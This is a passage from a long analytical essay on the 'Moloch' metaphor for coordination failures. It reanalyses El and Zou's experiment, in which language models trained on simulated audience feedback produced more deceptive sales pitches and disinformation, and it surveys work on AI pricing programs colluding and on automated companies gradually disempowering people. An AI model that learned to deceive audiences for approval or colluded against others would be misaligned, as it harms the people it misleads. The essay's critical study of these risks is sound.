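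El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales, which means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3 percent of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. The abstract also combines results from different experiments. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent, but the 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. In the election results, the vote figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from the same experiment.

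These are some of the results with each model's gains and misbehaviour side by side:

| Task and problem | Model and training | Contests won against untrained self | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
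| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand, and even that is doubtful. El and Zou averaged three runs of the grader. In two of them, it flagged 26 of Llama's 1,024 pitches both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other run, where the count rose from 18 to 28.

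The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported, since there were about 17 bad posts before training and about 49 after in all three grading runs. But repeating the grading doesn't show how much the results would vary if El and Zou repeated the training. An editor who commented on Liberman's post at Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of figures like 188.6 percent. The criticism seems fair, because counts this small support little more than "roughly tripled."

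Another worry about simulated audiences is that gpt-4o-mini may choose things that people wouldn't. El and Zou tested this for one case. They showed 38 people 49 pairs of sales pitches, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is very close to the simulated result. But El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, and they came from few people judging few products, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

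The participants also had only the pitches to judge by. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and received a plastic one could send it back and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users may know enough to punish invented claims, and that training on those users' reactions might produce less misbehaviour.

El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a simulated audience of characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more contests. Populist language rose by an average of 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by 18.0 percent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the others depend more on how they describe the audience.

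The experiment does not reproduce a multipolar trap. During training, a model's messages compete only with other messages by the same model, so no rival has to lower its standards to keep up. El and Zou show what can happen when a model adapts to an audience, which is one step in Alexander's story, but they don't show competitors copying one another until the advantage disappears. They did meet a restraint of the kind Alexander hopes for when they tried to train gpt-4o-mini itself to write election messages and OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. The system accepted the sales and social media versions.

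Training reliably increased success with the audience, but its effect on honesty varied. After text feedback, the two models' rates of social media disinformation were much closer together than before training. Perhaps this audience liked a certain amount of invented detail and training moved both models towards it, although two models are too few to establish that. Llama did not get worse, contrary to what we would expect if Moloch wanted lies.

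## What is lost when many kinds of failure share one name?

El and Zou applied the name Moloch to an experiment in which no rival had to lower its standards to keep up. Alexander's original fourteen examples already worked in at least four different ways.

| How it works | Examples |
|---|---|
| Each participant gains by defecting, whatever the others do | The prisoner's dilemma, the polluted lake, states that cut taxes and rules to attract business |
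| Rivals keep raising their bids for a fixed prize | Dollar auctions, arms races, families who need two incomes to buy a house |
| Those who make the sacrifice multiply or replace the rest | Starving rats, ruthless companies, early farmers, cancer cells |
| A custom wastes effort, but nobody gains by dropping it alone | Education, science, subsidies to corporations, the United States Congress |

Some examples belong in more than one row. An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each country decides once whether to arm, but it is more like an auction if each keeps responding to the other's last purchase.

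Alexander thinks an outside force, usually social stigma, stops the competition in the last four examples from reaching its extreme. For example, a university that openly sold degrees would lose its reputation. But employers still favour graduates of prestigious universities, so students struggle to get into them, and a student who ignores prestige has a harder time finding a job.

Readers can easily lose the distinction between races to the bottom and other kinds of failure. The blog post *Notes From Moloch* sorts most of Alexander's examples under two headings and puts education, science, corruption and politics under "race to the bottom", even though Alexander had set those four apart because they are not races to the bottom.

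### Remedies that suit one mechanism

In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest gets the dollar. Suppose Carol has bid 90 cents and Dan has bid 95. If Carol stops, she loses 90 cents, whereas if she bids a dollar and wins, she breaks even. Dan must then either lose 95 cents or bid $1.05 in the hope of losing only 5 cents. Each new bid looks worthwhile if it ends the auction, so together the two can pay far more than a dollar.

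Nintil's remedy is to explain the game before the bidding starts. That should work, because staying out costs nothing. It would not help Alder and Birch, who already understand their game and race anyway. Martin Shubik, the economist who described the auction in 1971, warned against applying the auction too freely to conflicts between countries, because governments can negotiate and send signals in ways that bidders cannot.

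The two-income trap needs a different remedy. Families want houses near good schools, so they take second jobs to outbid one another, and much of the extra income goes to whoever owns the houses. In a passage quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander says that families without a second job will be left behind unless a government is willing to ban second jobs. But under a ban, families would still compete for too few houses, bidding with their savings or working longer hours at one job. A ban would also hurt everyone who wants a second job for its own sake. A city could stop much of the bidding by opening more good schools, or by admitting children to the existing ones by lottery instead of address.

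Bribery shows that two similar-looking games can need different treatment. Suppose two firms compete for public contracts with the same payoffs as Alder and Birch, so that bribing earns a firm 2 points more than honesty if its rival is honest and 1 point more if its rival also bribes. Now suppose one payoff changes because officials in a mostly honest market report bribes, so a firm that bribes against an honest rival gets 2 points instead of 5. Honesty against an honest rival still earns 3, so each firm now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Each firm does better by being honest if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be honest.

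An outside body could help by certifying honest firms, since each firm would then know whether the other was honest. In the original game, the same certificate would make matters worse, because a firm that learned its rival was honest would gain 2 points by bribing, when it might have expected to gain only 1. The certificate would deter bribery there only if losing it meant losing more than 2 points.

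Scholars disagree about which game real corruption resembles. *Corruption is not mainly an assurance problem* (2019), a post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, argues against several who favour the assurance game, in which each person's choice "depends on expectations regarding how others will act". Nichols and the economist Avinash Dixit each recommend some form of certification, though Dixit is less sure which game applies. Calling corruption Molochian would not help settle the question, because both games have an outcome that everyone dislikes.

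Explanations and certificates are useless against cancer. A doctor has to kill the dividing cells or slow them down, and the treatment itself affects which cells survive. If a drug kills 99 percent of a tumour and the remaining cells are resistant, the tumour can grow back in a form the drug no longer treats.

### Cases that may not be coordination failures

Nintil makes the more basic objection that some of the examples aren't coordination failures. He thinks "Moloch" can mean ignorance of a better arrangement, irrational choices, bad incentives, the flaws of human biology, or a mixture of these. Under Alexander's general rule, competitors always sacrifice a value, as the rats do when they give up art. Nintil asks which value the players sacrifice in a prisoner's dilemma or in a dollar auction, where the bidders just lose money.

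Sweatshops are his best case. Alexander argues that intense competition prevents companies from paying a living wage. Nintil answers that the owners don't seem to care much about their workers, and that they conceal what they know about unsafe buildings. If so, the conditions reflect what the owners prefer, and no agreement among them would change anything. (He also thinks sweatshop jobs usually pay better than the alternatives, although he supports some safety standards.)

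One way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask how an owner would respond to a law that bound every factory equally. An owner who wants fire exits but fears losing orders to cheaper rivals should welcome it, while one who would rather keep the money will lobby against it and then try to evade the inspectors. The law may be a good idea in either case, but the government needs a much larger enforcement budget if owners are unwilling. If the workers don't know which buildings are dangerous, publishing the inspection reports could help before any law passes.

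Nintil's two explanations can also both be true. If factories with considerate owners went bankrupt years ago, the remaining owners may be callous because of competition. They would oppose the law, but replacing them with kinder people would do little good, because the kinder owners would lose orders too.

His account of farming is less convincing. Early farmers probably ate worse and worked harder than the foragers they displaced, and Nintil blames ignorance of diet and a taste for war. But farming could have made people worse off without either. If a new crop doubles the food a valley produces, the first farmers eat well and raise more children, and the population grows until each person has no more food than before and has to work harder for it. Economists have modelled the change in roughly this way, assuming that people choose sensibly throughout. Even a farmer who foresaw this might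 have planted the crop, since the harm fell mostly on descendants.

Nintil also denies that corporate subsidies are a case of Moloch, because the companies and their employees want the money and many taxpayers don't know about it. He is right that not everybody dislikes the outcome, but taxpayers still have a coordination problem. A subsidy of $100 million costs each of 100 million taxpayers a dollar, so none of them has much reason to spend a week fighting it, while the company that receives it can afford a full-time lobbyist. Solving this problem requires someone to organize the taxpayers, and an agreement among companies is irrelevant to it.

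### What a shared name is good for

A defender of the name can accept all these differences and reply that people have to notice a trap before they can classify it. *Notes From Moloch*, for example, quotes the essay and then describes a local school system that moved the first day of term from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for end-of-year tests. It predicts that other schools will have to follow, and that families will lose the part of August when parents usually take leave. Alexander never mentions school calendars, but his rats and fish farmers evidently helped one reader recognize something similar close to home, which a formal definition might not have done. The same post put science and education under the wrong heading, so the name helped its writer more with noticing traps than with classifying them.

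Other readers complained that everything in the essay already had a name. One early commenter doubted that it was about just one concept and listed some of those it combined, including externalities (costs that fall on other people) and asymmetric information. Garrett Hardin had written about the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968. By the 1970s, researchers from several disciplines had noticed the resemblance between such cases, already grouped them under one name, "social traps", and begun to classify them.

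Giving an old result a new name does little harm if readers can still find the old name. Readers who know the lake's pollution only as Moloch will mostly find other essays about Moloch. The term "externality" would lead them to pollution charges and the conditions under which those charges work.

### Classifications without a god

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing categories in *Moloch's Toolbox*, a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, whose explanations don't depend on Moloch despite the title. His main example is a formula that American hospitals gave intravenously to babies who could not digest food. Its designers had treated fat as a single nutrient and used soybean oil, which has the wrong mixture of fats for a baby. Yudkowsky cites a small trial in babies who already had liver damage. Of the 42 who switched to fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant.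 Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed a transplant. For years only one American hospital could provide the better formula.

He divides the causes of such failures into three categories.

- *The people who decide don't benefit.* A large study could have settled the matter, but journals and universities reward discoveries, so researchers who confirmed someone else's finding would have gained little.
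- *The people who decide can't get reliable information.* Anyone who knew about the danger was competing for attention with hundreds of other alarmed people, and listeners had no easy way to tell who was right.
- *Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium.* Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send those journals their best work, which keeps the journals prestigious. A journal with better standards would start with neither good papers nor influence over hiring.

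Each category has a different possible remedy. A charity could pay for the large study, or a trusted body could check the alarming claims and publish its verdicts. The journals are harder to change, because many universities and researchers would have to switch at about the same time. But helping the babies did not require changing the journals. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, approved a fish-oil product for babies like these in 2018.

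Yudkowsky calls the categories somewhat arbitrary and says he fits mental biases into the second by "a clever sleight-of-hand". Selection has no obvious place among them either, because cancer cells, for example, make no decisions and information would not help them.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *miscoordination*, the systems share a goal but fail to reach it, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid a collision and swerve in the same direction. In *conflict*, they have different goals. In *collusion*, they cooperate in a way that harms others, as when two pricing programs learn to keep prices high. The report lists selection pressure separately, as a factor that can make any of these failures worse.

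The name "Moloch" hides collusion more completely than any other category. If the world's trouble is a failure to coordinate, more coordination sounds like the cure, and a reformer might strengthen an arrangement that a competition authority would break up. Two car makers whose vehicles swerve into each other need a common rule of the road, but two sellers with matching high prices may need to know less about each other.

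Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, took another approach in a 2021 essay on *robust agent-agnostic processes*, his term for processes that keep heading the same way whichever agents carry them out. In his main story, companies use AI to automate their management and then everything else, and the companies that automate fastest take business from the rest. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another and use up resources that people need to live. If one board of directors refused to take part, another company would fill its orders.

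Critch's idea lets reformers ask what would happen if other people filled the same positions, and they can sometimes observe the answer when a company changes owners. If factory conditions improve under kinder owners and stay improved, the previous owners' preferences were the problem. If the kinder owners soon adopt the same practices or go out of business, the government will have to change the conditions under which factories compete.

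*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains how such a process might affect a whole society. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens even if no AI system tries to seize power. The effects could also spread, since a government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrain those companies. Alexander had a similar worry about coffee workers and robots. Kulveit and colleagues express it in quantities that a government could track, such as the share of income that goes to human labour. Their forecast could be wrong, but a government that did so would have some chance of finding out in time.

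### A god for every complaint?

Richard Ngo's 2023 dialogue *Meditations on Mot* asks whether Moloch explains anything that another god could not explain just as well. Its main speaker, Carl, blames almost all suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the lack of technology. Carl sees Mot in every disease that no one can cure yet and in every city without buildings several miles high. His friend Allen objects that no single force holds technology back, because people start without it and inventing things is hard. Carl agrees, and asks why the same objection doesn't apply to Moloch, since people also start without coordination.

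Allen thinks coordination is different because people could "just agree" to act together. Carl calls this an appeal to magic. Someone had to invent the limited liability company, which lets strangers invest together without risking everything they own, just as someone had to invent the steam engine. People who can see a better arrangement still have to build trust, bargain over the details and fix whatever goes wrong. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry, but not as an explanation of why the world is as it is.

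Carl shows that a writer can invent a god for almost any complaint by imagining a being who withholds whatever the world lacks. But blaming Moloch is more informative than blaming Mot. Someone who calls the lake a coordination failure is claiming that the farmers already have filters, that all of them would earn more if everyone used one, and that each still gains by switching theirs off. Any of those claims could turn out to be false, whereas someone who says "We lack miles-high buildings because of Mot" is claiming only that we lack them.

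Moloch keeps this advantage only while writers use the name narrowly. Once it also covers callous owners, casinos and a shortage of good institutions, a reader learns about as much from it as from Mot. One commenter on the dialogue suggested splitting Mot into smaller gods that people could kill one at a time, which amounts to sorting problems by their causes and giving each a god's name. The Yoruba of West Africa, for example, had a god of smallpox, Sopona, and vaccination has already eradicated the disease.

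### An early start to the school year

The school calendar in *Notes From Moloch* can be described both ways. In the Moloch version, one school system sacrificed August for higher scores and the others must now follow, until they are all level again and August is gone for good. A reformer who accepts this version will try to get every school to stop at once, most likely through a state law setting an earliest date for the start of term. The law would protect August, but schools would still want higher scores and might get them by cutting art and music.

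Described without Moloch, the problem is that schools are judged by a test on a fixed date, so a school that opens two weeks earlier gets ten more days of teaching before it. A reformer who sees the problem this way will ask whoever runs the test to let each school take it after the same number of teaching days, say 150. Schools would then gain no advantage by opening early, and none would have to trust the others not to.

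The second description also raises a question about what families have lost. If the school year is still the same length, it ends two weeks earlier, and children get their missing days of August back in June. But parents take leave and summer camps open in August. So before doing anything about the test, the reformer should ask the camps and the larger local employers whether they would move their dates.

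## Do writers who use the figures slip back into blaming a villain?

The charge is that writers who use these figures reason as if Moloch and Azathoth had intentions, even though nobody in this literature believes in the gods. Someone who describes an early start of term as a sacrifice to Moloch, for example, knows that no demon set the date.

We can check this by taking each sentence that gives a process an intention and restating it in terms of payoffs or copying rates. The intention was shorthand if the writer's conclusion still follows, and otherwise the writer was relying on it.

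### What Moloch does in Alexander's essay

The first of the eight numbered parts of *Meditations on Moloch* includes Alexander's disclaimer that treating the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one. He then keeps Moloch out of his explanations for a long time. The fourteen examples are about what a rat, a fish farmer or a member of Congress stands to gain, and Moloch's name appears only in the lines of Ginsberg's poem that Alexander quotes between them.

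Moloch first acts in part three, where he devises traps. In part four he may demand one last sacrifice, consciousness. By part eight, rival gods sit on dark thrones and laugh at their opponent. Most of the sentences in between are easy to restate without the personification.

| Alexander's wording | The same claim without an intention | Does his conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Without a central authority we face every trap "Moloch can devise" | Traps appear wherever giving up a value brings an advantage | Yes |
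| The tasks Moloch does for us "move to his advantage rather than ours" | Winning customers or votes can come apart from serving people well | Yes |
| Competition and optimization "fully intend to deny us even one lousy galaxy" | Whoever leaves a galaxy unused loses it to someone who doesn't | Yes, if nothing restrains the competition |
| The rulers of the universe "want us dead" | Competition protects people only while that helps somebody win | Only in part |
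| "Only another god can kill Moloch" | Only a power greater than all the competitors can end competition everywhere | No, unless competition has to end everywhere |

The line about the galaxy is easy to defend, though it looks like the plainest lapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that even people who would gladly hand the universe to a superintelligence could keep one galaxy for humanity while giving up almost nothing. Alexander replies that competition cannot agree to such a deal. Just before the line, he points out that rats filling an island don't set part of it aside for artists, and cancer cells don't spare the lungs. He also calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" in the same sentence that gives them intentions, so the contradiction is surely deliberate.

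"Want us dead" is harder to excuse. In part six Alexander writes that evolution "doesn't care", but in part seven he writes that the rulers of the universe want to kill us, says he is not "down with that plan", and proposes to defeat them and take their place. A god who hates people and a process that ignores them do the same damage when people are in the way, but they behave differently when people are useful. Alexander's coffee plantation treats its workers tolerably for as long as it needs them, which a god who wanted them dead would hardly allow. If the process is indifferent, reformers can protect people by keeping their welfare tied to competitive success. Alexander expects machines to break that tie, but this forecast about technology doesn't depend on Moloch wanting anything.

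Alexander is also inconsistent about bargaining. In part seven he calls it hubris to expect God to let people prosper in return for submission, but in part eight he says Moloch "always and everywhere offers the same deal". Perhaps the deal promises power but not survival, though Alexander doesn't explain this.

### Does a hostile god call for a friendly one?

Near the end of the essay, Alexander writes that people will find Moloch's offer irresistible as long as it stays open, "So we need to close the offer." This is sound advice, and it makes sense without a demon. People close the offer by changing the payoffs so that giving up the value no longer brings an advantage, as the pollution charge did on the lake. But in the next sentence Alexander writes that only another god can kill Moloch.

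The god Alexander has in mind is a superintelligent AI that shares human values. He calls it a Gardener, because "the opposite of a trap is a garden", and he wants to install it over the universe. Bostrom calls this kind of arrangement a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top and no serious rivals.

Alexander's case for the Gardener can be made without mentioning gods. Suppose one country controls competition within its borders by banning dangerous research and making companies serve the public. Other countries don't, and they compete with it through trade, ideas or armies. The careful country can lose, copy them, or spend more and more on defence. Any alliance that leaves somebody out has the same problem, so Alexander concludes that only a ruler over everything would be safe.

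This shows that a partial remedy can fail. Alexander treats it as showing that they all will, and here the figure does seem to influence him. If one enemy is behind every trap, a clean lake is a minor gain against an enemy that is still winning elsewhere. But the lake may stay clean if the traps are separate, because some agreements make their members stronger than outsiders. Its farms make money, while those on a rival lake where nobody filters make none, so the rivals are no great threat.

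Some remedies also need no ruler, such as the farmers' all-or-nothing contract. One reader of the essay on LessWrong suggested that individual scientists praise colleagues whose methods are stricter than average and criticise those whose methods are laxer. No one has to wait for anyone else, and if enough scientists do it, strict methods begin to help a career. (This does assume that scientists care what those particular colleagues think.)

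Other readers doubted that any ruler could stand outside competition. Alexander describes a monarch as an "unincentivized incentivizer" who has won every contest and so is free of Moloch, although he worries about a bad monarch's whims. These readers answered that kings must keep rewarding their generals and officials to stay on the throne. A superintelligence might have no generals to please, but the people building it have rivals, and such a large prize affects how they behave.

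Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each hope to build the Gardener. A careful project has an 80 percent chance of producing a friendly one, and a hasty project has a 50 percent chance. Failure is worth nothing to either company. If both are careful or both are hasty, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, it always finishes first. Alder values its own friendly Gardener at 100 and Birch's at *v*, since Birch may have different ideas about what is good for people.

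If Birch is careful, Alder gets 40 + 0.4*v* from care and 50 from haste, so haste is better only if *v* is below 25. If Birch is hasty, Alder gets 0.5*v* from care and 25 + 0.25*v* from haste, so haste is better for any *v* below 100. Rivals who hope to install a Gardener can therefore start the kind of race that the Gardener was meant to end, and the danger is greatest when they disagree about values.

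Alexander's phrase "human values" obscures the fact that people disagree about values. In *Rat King 1518*, a blogger critical of Alexander asks what the Gardener should do when people's values conflict, and who will be shut out of the garden. Murderers, for example, are human, though murder is hardly a human value. The blogger quotes the jurist Carl Schmitt's remark that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat", but concedes that using it against Alexander is unfair.

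A better reason for doubt, from the same essay, is that a group can coordinate very well and still exploit some of its members. Leafcutter ants bring leaves to a fungus, eat parts of it and carry it to new nests. Thomas Friedrich, whom the blogger quotes, suspects that the fungus benefits little. It shows few signs of sexual reproduction, which organisms tend to give up when they have nothing to spare, and it cannot leave. If he is right, the ants take the whole surplus from an arrangement that works smoothly.

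Alexander acknowledges that perfect coordination carries the risk of a tyrant like Stalin, and writes that we have to "hold our noses" over the trade-off. Carlsmith comments that by the end of the essay Alexander seems to have picked a side and to be willing to risk Stalin, "at least substantially". The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards also complained, asking why he had "to go transhumanist at the end".

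Personifying kindness as a friendly god causes a different problem, because it makes the survival of kindness seem mysterious. Alexander calls this god Elua, a name from the Kushiel fantasy novels, and makes him the god of flowers, free love, art and everything fragile. The other gods despise Elua but keep meeting with "unfortunate accidents", and "no one knows exactly how" he survives. Yet Alexander had already explained how kindness survives in part three, with his four restraints on competition. Carlsmith asks where goodness would get such a power if it is only one of many goals an agent might have.

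One possible answer is that goodness sometimes helps people compete. The hosts of Very Bad Wizards wondered whether Alexander had overlooked the work of Joseph Henrich and Robert Frank. Frank, an economist, argued that people with a conscience make attractive partners because others can often tell that they won't cheat. In the first table for Alder and Birch, careful companies would earn 3 each if they could recognise one another and deal only among themselves, and the hasty ones would earn 1. That depends on how hard a conscience is to fake, but researchers could at least investigate this mechanism, unlike Elua's accidents.

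### Fighting the final boss

An illustrated primer on Moloch, posted to LessWrong, begins with lizards at an airport baggage claim. A few crowd the conveyor belt to watch for their bags, which blocks the view of those behind, so they push forward too and everyone waits longer. Under a heading about who is to blame, the primer names "Moloch." It explains the problem through incentives, even though the question of blame suggests a villain. Its solution is also about incentives, and has the passengers stand behind a yellow line until they see their own bags.

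The writer does slip later, when working out what Moloch's original worshippers should have done. The first recommendation is to stop the sacrifices and starve the tyrant, even if he kills some of them in revenge. This requires a tyrant who makes threats and lives on what people give him. Nobody threatens the passengers at the baggage claim, and nobody starves when they step back from the belt. (The writer then finds a better answer for the worshippers, which is to give up the wars for which they wanted Moloch's help.)

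Even people who reject Alexander's argument use combat language, as in the title of Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. Such language went furthest in cryptocurrency. MolochDAO adopted the figure during the 2018 and 2019 slump in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. It is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group whose members pool money and vote on how to spend it under rules that run as software. The blogger Futuristic Lawyer wrote in *The Invisible Enemy of Coordination Failure* (2022) that Moloch became the "final boss of humanity", a final boss being the last opponent in a video game. In the title of MolochDAO's founding paper, Ameen Soleimani and others promised to beat the tragedy of the commons.

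For MolochDAO, slaying Moloch meant paying for shared software that many Ethereum companies needed and none wanted to fund alone. Suppose an upgrade costs $100,000 and is worth $3,000 to each of a hundred companies. No company would buy it by itself, but if at least 34 split the bill, each pays $2,941 or less and comes out ahead. MolochDAO made joining less risky by letting members who disliked a grant withdraw with their share of the money. But companies were still tempted to stay out, because they would get the upgrade free without joining.

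The group that describes its enemy most melodramatically chose a fairly modest remedy, a shared fund with a right to leave, which suggests that personifying a trap need not lead to a call for a ruler. Futuristic Lawyer also says that people who act out of self-interest "are not necessarily evil" and that the systems are "just broken".

### Does Moloch have an army?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described people as servants of the process. He had begun a series of posts in December 2019 by arguing that Moloch doesn't always win, because competition is seldom perfect, better organisations replace failing ones, and people keep coordinating even where in theory they can't. He then described "mazes", large organisations that fit Alexander's general rule because their middle managers compete so hard for promotion that they sacrifice everything else to it.

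At the end of the series, however, Zvi writes that self-interest is "far from the whole picture". He thinks some people have a mindset that "instinctively and unselfishly opposes everything of value". In his view, these people don't calculate what they will gain, they promote others who share the mindset, and they are more common among the powerful than one would think. He also thinks mazes depend on them. He calls this Moloch's Army. He admits that he can't find a way to explain it without sounding crazy, and two years later he said he still owed readers the full account.

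Zvi is making a claim about the psychology of managers, and it might be true. It isn't personification, because managers have minds. But it comes close to blaming a villain, because it attributes the harm to people who would go on causing it under better incentives, and the obvious remedy is to keep them out of power.

Later in 2020, Zvi described a motive that could produce similar behaviour. *Motive Ambiguity* (Zvi, 2020) explains that people sometimes destroy value to prove their loyalty. In one example, a factory manager chooses between two methods that cost the same, one of which poisons the water supply. If the poisonous method were cheaper, choosing it would show only an interest in profit. Because it saves nothing, choosing it can show superiors that the manager puts pleasing them above everything else. A reviewer on LessWrong pointed out that the superiors could instead decide that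 the manager is incompetent.

One reader of the earlier series suggested that the two explanations might fit together because people come to worship whatever brings them success. A manager who wins promotions by destructive displays may end up valuing destruction for its own sake. To tell a loyal performer from a true member of the army, we would need to see what each does when no superior can find out. The performer should then choose the clean method. Zvi doesn't report any such observation, so there is little reason yet to prefer the army explanation to the incentive explanation.

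### Taking the other side

The British philosopher Nick Land looks at much the same processes and supports them. He calls them Gnon, which Alexander explains as a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God". On Alexander's account, Land thinks that societies defy natural law when, for example, they spend resources on people who could not survive alone, and that their decline is Gnon's fair punishment. Alexander replies that obedience earns no reward, because Gnon threatens death to those who don't work but those who do work die too.

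*Rat King 1518* explains Land's position more sympathetically. We can't work out what to want from facts about the world alone, so Land begins with the contests we are already in and adopts whatever goal would keep the most options open. Modern life has already turned some means into ends. People first wanted money to buy things, and then businesses began to pursue growth for its own sake. Land would let intelligence become an end in itself too. He then doesn't have to choose values, but he has to accept whatever wins.

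Carlsmith finds it unacceptable to worship strength unconditionally, because that would mean worshipping it even when it leads to prison camps or takes the form of self-copying machines that eat everything. He thinks very few accelerationists (people who want technology and markets to advance with little restraint) would go that far.

Land's use of the figure depends more on intention than Alexander's does. Historians could investigate whether certain policies lead to decline, but calling the decline a fair punishment assumes a judge and a crime. Moloch is portrayed as a monster and Gnon as a lawgiver, yet the competition behind them is the same, and nothing in how it works favours either portrayal. It is also easier to imagine someone pledging loyalty to a character than to an externality.

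### Can we distrust nature without treating it as a person?

Yudkowsky's Azathoth raises the problem less obviously, since Azathoth has no plans for anybody. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's attitude as *deep atheism*, a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. A deep atheist gives up God and also the substitutes that a shallow atheist may keep, such as the harmony of nature, the wisdom of traditions and the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is right and do it. Timothy Treadwell had the opposite attitude. He lived among grizzly bears and treated them gently until one ate him. Werner Herzog, who directed a film about him, accused him of ignoring nature's "overwhelming indifference".

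Carlsmith's main argument is about probability. If a good God made the world, we could expect things to be good underneath even when they look bad. Without one, we need evidence before we believe that any particular process serves us, because most ways the world could be are neither good nor bad. He compares this to shaking a box of sand. The result will almost certainly disappoint us if only sandcastles are good, but probably not if anything other than a sandcastle will do. So the argument depends on how particular our values are, and it doesn't require nature to be hostile. Yet after calling nature indifferent, Carlsmith describes her as "a terrible Mother" who "eats her babies for breakfast."

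A reader on LessWrong objected that trust and distrust are "social emotions", so anyone who feels either towards nature is already treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to religion than shallow atheism is, because it still treats nature as a person, but one to distrust rather than trust. A consistent atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, and then do the same for governments, corporations, AI and eventually the processes that make up our own minds.

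The reader is right about the feeling. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Most of a deep atheist's advice is still good as advice about reliance. People who say "Don't trust the ice" mean that we should measure its thickness before walking on it, not that the ice might betray us. We treat the ice as a person only if we expect it to notice our precautions and look for a way around them, as a swindler would.

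Selection falls somewhere between the ice and the swindler. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic should expect resistant bacteria to spread, which looks very much like a countermove. But selection can't hold resistant strains in reserve for a drug that no one has used, or pretend to be beaten so that the doctor stops treatment too early. Deep atheists can therefore expect selection to get around a precaution without expecting it to plan.

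*Rat King 1518* warns that a war on Moloch may be halfway to giving him what he wants, since this is how the blogger would play "in his shoes". The worry is sensible, because a struggle for power tends to reward those who will sacrifice the most to win it. We could look for evidence of this in how a reform movement chooses its leaders. Imagining ourselves as Moloch would instead lead us to look for a trap that somebody had laid.

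### In defence of the writers

The best reply to the charge that these writers blame a villain is that a villain has to know what he is doing. Yudkowsky calls evolution a "blind idiot god", and blindness and idiocy would excuse a human defendant. Alexander compares humanity to "gods being ordered around by a moron". Both writers say that no such being exists. Alexander almost never casts anything as a villain in his fourteen examples, because he explains each by what the participants stand to gain or by which of them survive.

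Alexander also uses Moloch to shift blame away from people. After describing how a plantation might drop its workers, he stresses that this is not the same as saying "capitalists are greedy". Some are, he writes, but others would be replaced by competitors if they behaved better. Whether companies really have so little choice is a separate question. Blaming an imaginary villain is much safer than blaming a real one, because an angry crowd can't hurt it.

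Researchers have had little trouble separating the name from the argument, either. The Future of Humanity Institute blogger who proposed research on the idea in *Moloch* expected to give it a more respectable and boring name. El and Zou kept the demon in their title, but they recommended stronger governance and carefully designed incentives, neither of which depends on the personification.

This defence is convincing about how the writers explain traps, but less so about what some of them would do next. Alexander began by saying there was no enemy, yet his Gardener has to defeat one. He calls his line about placating the other gods until people are strong enough to take them on "an excellent battle cry". It is, but it would not help the fish farmers work out how large the pollution charge should be.

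## How does describing a process as an agent affect readers?

Alexander and Yudkowsky know the mechanisms behind Moloch and Azathoth and can usually restate a colourful sentence literally, but a reader may know only the colourful version. Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagreed about whether describing processes as agents causes mistakes, and the obvious way to find out is to test such descriptions on readers.

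Psychologists have studied the effects of such descriptions using share prices, animals and crime, but the experiments below did not use Moloch or Azathoth. They also measured different things. A reader can understand how a process works but predict it badly, or predict it well but blame the wrong person, so a result about understanding, prediction or blame may tell us little about the other two.

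### What children learn about evolution

Legare, Lane and Evans (2013), in *Anthropomorphizing Science*, tested how three kinds of story about how animals had changed affected the understanding of 88 children aged 5 to 12. One kind described what the animals wanted, another described what they needed to survive, and the third explained natural selection accurately. The stories about wants were the least likely to lead children to an accurate interpretation. The stories about needs worked about as well as the accurate ones.

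That last result is surprising, because a giraffe's need for high leaves doesn't lengthen its neck any more than its wishes do. Legare and colleagues suggest that thinking about needs may be a step towards the real explanation. If so, the trouble came from mentioning minds rather than from all language that implies purpose. That is mildly encouraging for the "blind idiot god" metaphor, which presents evolution as mindless.

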